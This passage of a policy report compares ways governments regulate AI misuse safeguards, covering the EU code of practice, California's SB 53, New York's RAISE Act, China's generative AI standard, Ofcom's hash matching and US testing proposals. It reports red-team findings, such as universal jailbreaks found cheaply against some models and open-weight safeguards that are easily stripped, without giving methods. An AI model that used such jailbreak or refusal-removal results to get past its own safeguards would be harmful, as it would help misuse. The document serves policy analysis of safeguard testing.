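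Regulators can measure these outcomes well enough to identify very weak safeguards, but not well enough to rank the strongest ones. A low threshold with a wide margin, such as ten hours in each domain, would be much easier to defend in court than a high one.

### The argument for management-based rules

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that governments should mainly regulate how AI companies manage risk. They point out that rules generalise, so rules work best when products are similar and problems have well-understood causes. AI tools differ in purpose, design and training data, and they change quickly. Their harmful outputs may be too numerous to define or impossible for an outsider to monitor, and developers know far more about their products than regulators do.

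One of Coglianese and Crum's examples is a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban may make it harder for the developer to notice. They would instead require each company to document what its system is for and how it could fail, test it, fix any problems the tests reveal, and keep doing so. A regulator or outside auditor would review the work. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that its software had failed to identify the victim. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more tests at night.

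The approach has had some success in other industries. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which toxic air pollution fell after American states required factories to write pollution-prevention plans, and foodborne illness fell after food companies had to plan for contamination. The pollution study, published by the economist Lori Bennear in 2007, found that releases fell by nearly 30%, but that the effect faded after about six years. Companies may have made the easy improvements first, or stopped taking the plans seriously. Coglianese and Crum warn that companies can come to treat planning as a formality, and say that some kind of audit is necessary.

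Coglianese and Crum's case is strongest for AI as a whole, which includes film recommendations, cancer screening and hiring software. Misuse safeguards are a narrower problem. They accept that a specific rule can work when the risk is well defined, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm. A request for help making a nerve agent is closer to that example than to AI use in general. Chatbot misuse in cybersecurity is harder to define because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender.

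There is also evidence that a developer can have a safety plan and still have weak safeguards. Google and xAI had both published safety frameworks and signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice before FAR.AI tested their models in July 2026. FAR.AI's software found universal jailbreaks for both companies' models at a cost of under $300. Neither company necessarily broke its plan, since a plan can allow weak safeguards on a model that the company doesn't consider dangerous enough to need strong ones. But someone who read only the plans would have had trouble distinguishing these two companies from Anthropic and OpenAI.

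A rule that names a technology may do the most good at companies that currently run no safeguards. It specifies exactly what a small firm must install, and an official can check compliance without hiring hackers to test the system. Even a mediocre classifier will stop some careless users. The same rule adds little at a large laboratory, which already runs better safeguards than a legislator would think to require.

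Governments can also combine the approaches. Since the late 1990s, American meat plants have had to write plans for preventing contamination, and inspectors have tested the meat for salmonella to check whether the plans work. In 2001, a federal court ruled that the law didn't allow the government to shut down a Texas plant solely because it had repeatedly failed the salmonella tests. An AI law that combines a plan with a jailbreak test would have to state what happens when a company follows its plan but fails the test.

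### What the law required in late 2026

Most of the rules in the table require a plan. The British measures name a safeguard, though they concern images rather than language models.

| Rule | Main approach | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Management | Developers that sign it; the underlying law covers models that pose "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | Management | Developers of very large models, with more duties for those with over $500 million in revenue |
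| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Management | Much the same companies as in California |
| China's generative AI safety standard | A mixture of all three | Services offered to the public in China |
| Ofcom's hash-matching measures (UK) | Technology, with alternatives | Online services where people are likely to share images of child sexual abuse |

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can voluntarily use to meet these duties. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework for assessing and reducing risk, follow it, and report to the Commission on each model.

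The code lists filters on inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard, alongside training the model to refuse and giving access in stages. Whichever safeguards a developer chooses must be robust against jailbreaks, but the code sets no number of hours. Developers must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

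California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. They can't make false statements about it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't require a classifier or set a minimum standard for safeguards, so the safeguards a company must use depend on what it promised in its plan.

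The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have gone further by banning developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature agreed to replace most of it with text close to California's, though New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says both states' laws already require testing, a published safety framework and reports on each model's risks.

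China has the most detailed requirements. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect in November 2025. Companies must use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type, and suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited content. They must have enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 kinds of risk.

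An appendix on checking compliance describes a list of at least 10,000 keywords that the company updates every week. Testers also ask the model at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Much like the draft, this test sets an outcome and limits false refusals.

However, the standard covers different risks. Its keyword list covers risks such as subversion, separatism, pornography, terrorism and discrimination, but has no separate category for biological weapons or hacking. The questions a model should answer are about subjects such as Chinese history, culture and heroes, not virology or penetration testing. A Chinese model can therefore meet the standard and still help with the hacking tasks that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did little to resist.

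The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's raw output, before any other processing, so a model that gives too many prohibited answers fails even if an output filter would block them. The keyword list, however, counts as a safeguard on the service. DeepSeek, which uses keywords as the first stage of its own system, helped draft the standard.

The keyword list is less legally binding than its precise numbers make it look. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier version that had the list in the main text. The final version moves it to an appendix "for reference". The whole document is also a recommended standard rather than a mandatory one, though Tech Jacks Solutions, a company that publishes compliance guides, says such standards become binding in practice when regulators use them in enforcement. In a note to its translation of the final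 version, CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

A company can also easily comply with a keyword-list requirement without serving its purpose. The appendix asks for at least 200 words for each of eight risks and 100 for each of nine others, or 2,500 in total. A company could fill the other 7,500 places with spelling variants. Updating the list every week takes a small firm about as much staff time as a large one, which at half a day a week is 26 working days a year.

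Ofcom, the British communications regulator, recommends a specific technology, hash matching, in its code of practice. Hash matching turns an image into a short identifier and compares it with those of known child abuse images, and it still works if someone has resized or slightly edited the picture. Ofcom recommends it for services with over 7 million monthly British users if they have at least a medium risk of such images, and for those with over 700,000 if the risk is high. It also recommends it for high-risk file-sharing services of any size, because offenders often choose small ones.

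The user thresholds reflect costs that don't fall when a service has fewer users. A company has to obtain a database of codes, connect the software and have people review the matches. If this costs an illustrative £70,000 a year, a service with 700,000 users pays 10 pence per user, and one with 7,000 users pays £10. British law requires Ofcom to consider whether a measure is proportionate for services of different sizes.

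Ofcom's measures also avoid the main weakness of a technology rule. A company that follows the code counts as having met its legal duty, but it can use another method if it keeps a record and can show that the method also meets the duty. A regulator could treat AI safeguards the same way by publishing a yearly list of acceptable guard models and settings. Small firms could pick one from the list, while Anthropic could keep developing cheaper systems. Guard models would be less reliable than hash matching as a listed technology, though, because attackers can always reword a request, while the known images that hash matching detects stay the same.

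### American testing and Amodei's proposals

The United States has no federal law that requires misuse safeguards. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to require tests for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

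The framework may be less voluntary than it sounds. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October by the legal publication Lawfare, describes it as a licensing system in practice. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department restored access on 1 July. This power gives the government a strong way to enforce safeguards, but companies can't plan for an unwritten standard.

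A mandatory test could also fail for lack of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each test takes one team three weeks, and the deadline is 30 days. If three developers submit models on the same day, one model could be released before its test is finished. The institute also suggests that, because there are only about five leading laboratories, the government could run the tests itself instead of waiting for an industry of private assessors to develop.

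Anthropic's proposed framework (2026) would require developers of the most capable models to test them for catastrophic risks, hire outside evaluators and disclose the results. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and the evaluators could have no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Without it, a developer could hire several evaluators and publish the best result, taking advantage of the fact that jailbreak test results depend partly on chance.

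In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Three directly concern safeguards: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The other two would slow down AI development. Embedded evaluators could deal with one of the main problems with a management-based rule, because they could see whether a classifier was running and what its threshold was. But they might become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day. Anthropic has voluntarily started working with such evaluators.

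Amodei's proposals would add outside checks to the company's own plan, but they don't require a specific level of resistance to jailbreaks. Under a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A court might never find that a model met that threshold, even if it helped criminals attack one hospital after another.

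It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

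### Helping small firms comply

Exempting small firms makes sense when they can do little harm. A tutoring company that builds on a supplier's protected model doesn't need a 900-hour test. But a small company that hosts a powerful open-weight model may pose more risk than a large company with a weak one. The $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 doesn't account for this difference. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so the law's duty to publish a plan wouldn't have applied to it in 2026, however capable its models were. Ofcom's treatment of file-sharing services is a better precedent, because high risk counts for more than a small number of users.

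Firms could also share the cost of tests. If 20 hosts run the same model with the same guard model and settings, they can split one $60,000 test and pay $3,000 each. The result would apply only to that combination, since a host that raised the threshold or rewrote the guard's policy would have a different safeguard. A regulator could approve complete packages and require a new test only when someone changes an important part. This would suit hosts of popular open-weight models better than firms with unusual products.

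Governments and large companies can also subsidise the tools. Microsoft gives qualifying organisations free use of PhotoDNA, its hash-matching software. The internet company Cloudflare has offered its customers a free scanning tool since 2019, which website owners can use without building anything. For AI safeguards, the most useful subsidy would probably pay for labelled examples, expert testing and guard models that can assess biological content.

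Cheaper computing would help small firms less. SB 53 created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support research and safe AI development. Researchers may benefit from it, but computing made up less than 4% of the small firm's safeguard costs in the earlier example.

A government can also make testing a condition of entering its market. Even a developer with no interest in safety would then have a strong reason to comply, because it would lose all its sales there if it failed. The requirement would also apply to foreign companies, as the EU's AI Act does when they offer models in Europe. Testing delays would hurt small firms most, since a large developer can keep selling its older models while it waits. Fixed deadlines would protect small firms, but only if the testers had enough staff to meet them. A government could begin by requiring tests only for models it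 buys itself, as FAR.AI suggests, so that a company that failed would lose one customer rather than the whole national market.

### Open-weight models in law

The training thresholds can miss capable open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The European Commission can add a model to the high-risk group even if it is below the EU's threshold, but California's duties apply only above its own. As developers learn to train good models with less computation, more such models will fall outside these laws.

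Neither law reaches most of the people who remove a model's safeguards. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The EU also lets developers of free and open-source models skip some paperwork, unless their models pose systemic risk.

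China's standard covers more of the companies between developers and users. It applies to anyone who offers a service to the public, including through an API, so a host in China has to run the checks even if it didn't develop the model. It also requires keyword filters on models that run on a customer's own device. But because the standard regulates services, it doesn't apply to publishing model weights for people abroad.

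The draft outcome rule would be hardest on open-weight developers if it applied to the weights. Users can remove the safeguards, and the AI Security Institute points out that the developer can't fix a weakness after release. Experts could break the safeguards of any capable open-weight model within 100 hours, so the rule would effectively ban publishing one. A government that doesn't want a ban could apply the outcome rule to hosted services and require open-weight developers to remove a model's refusals and test what it can do before publishing it.
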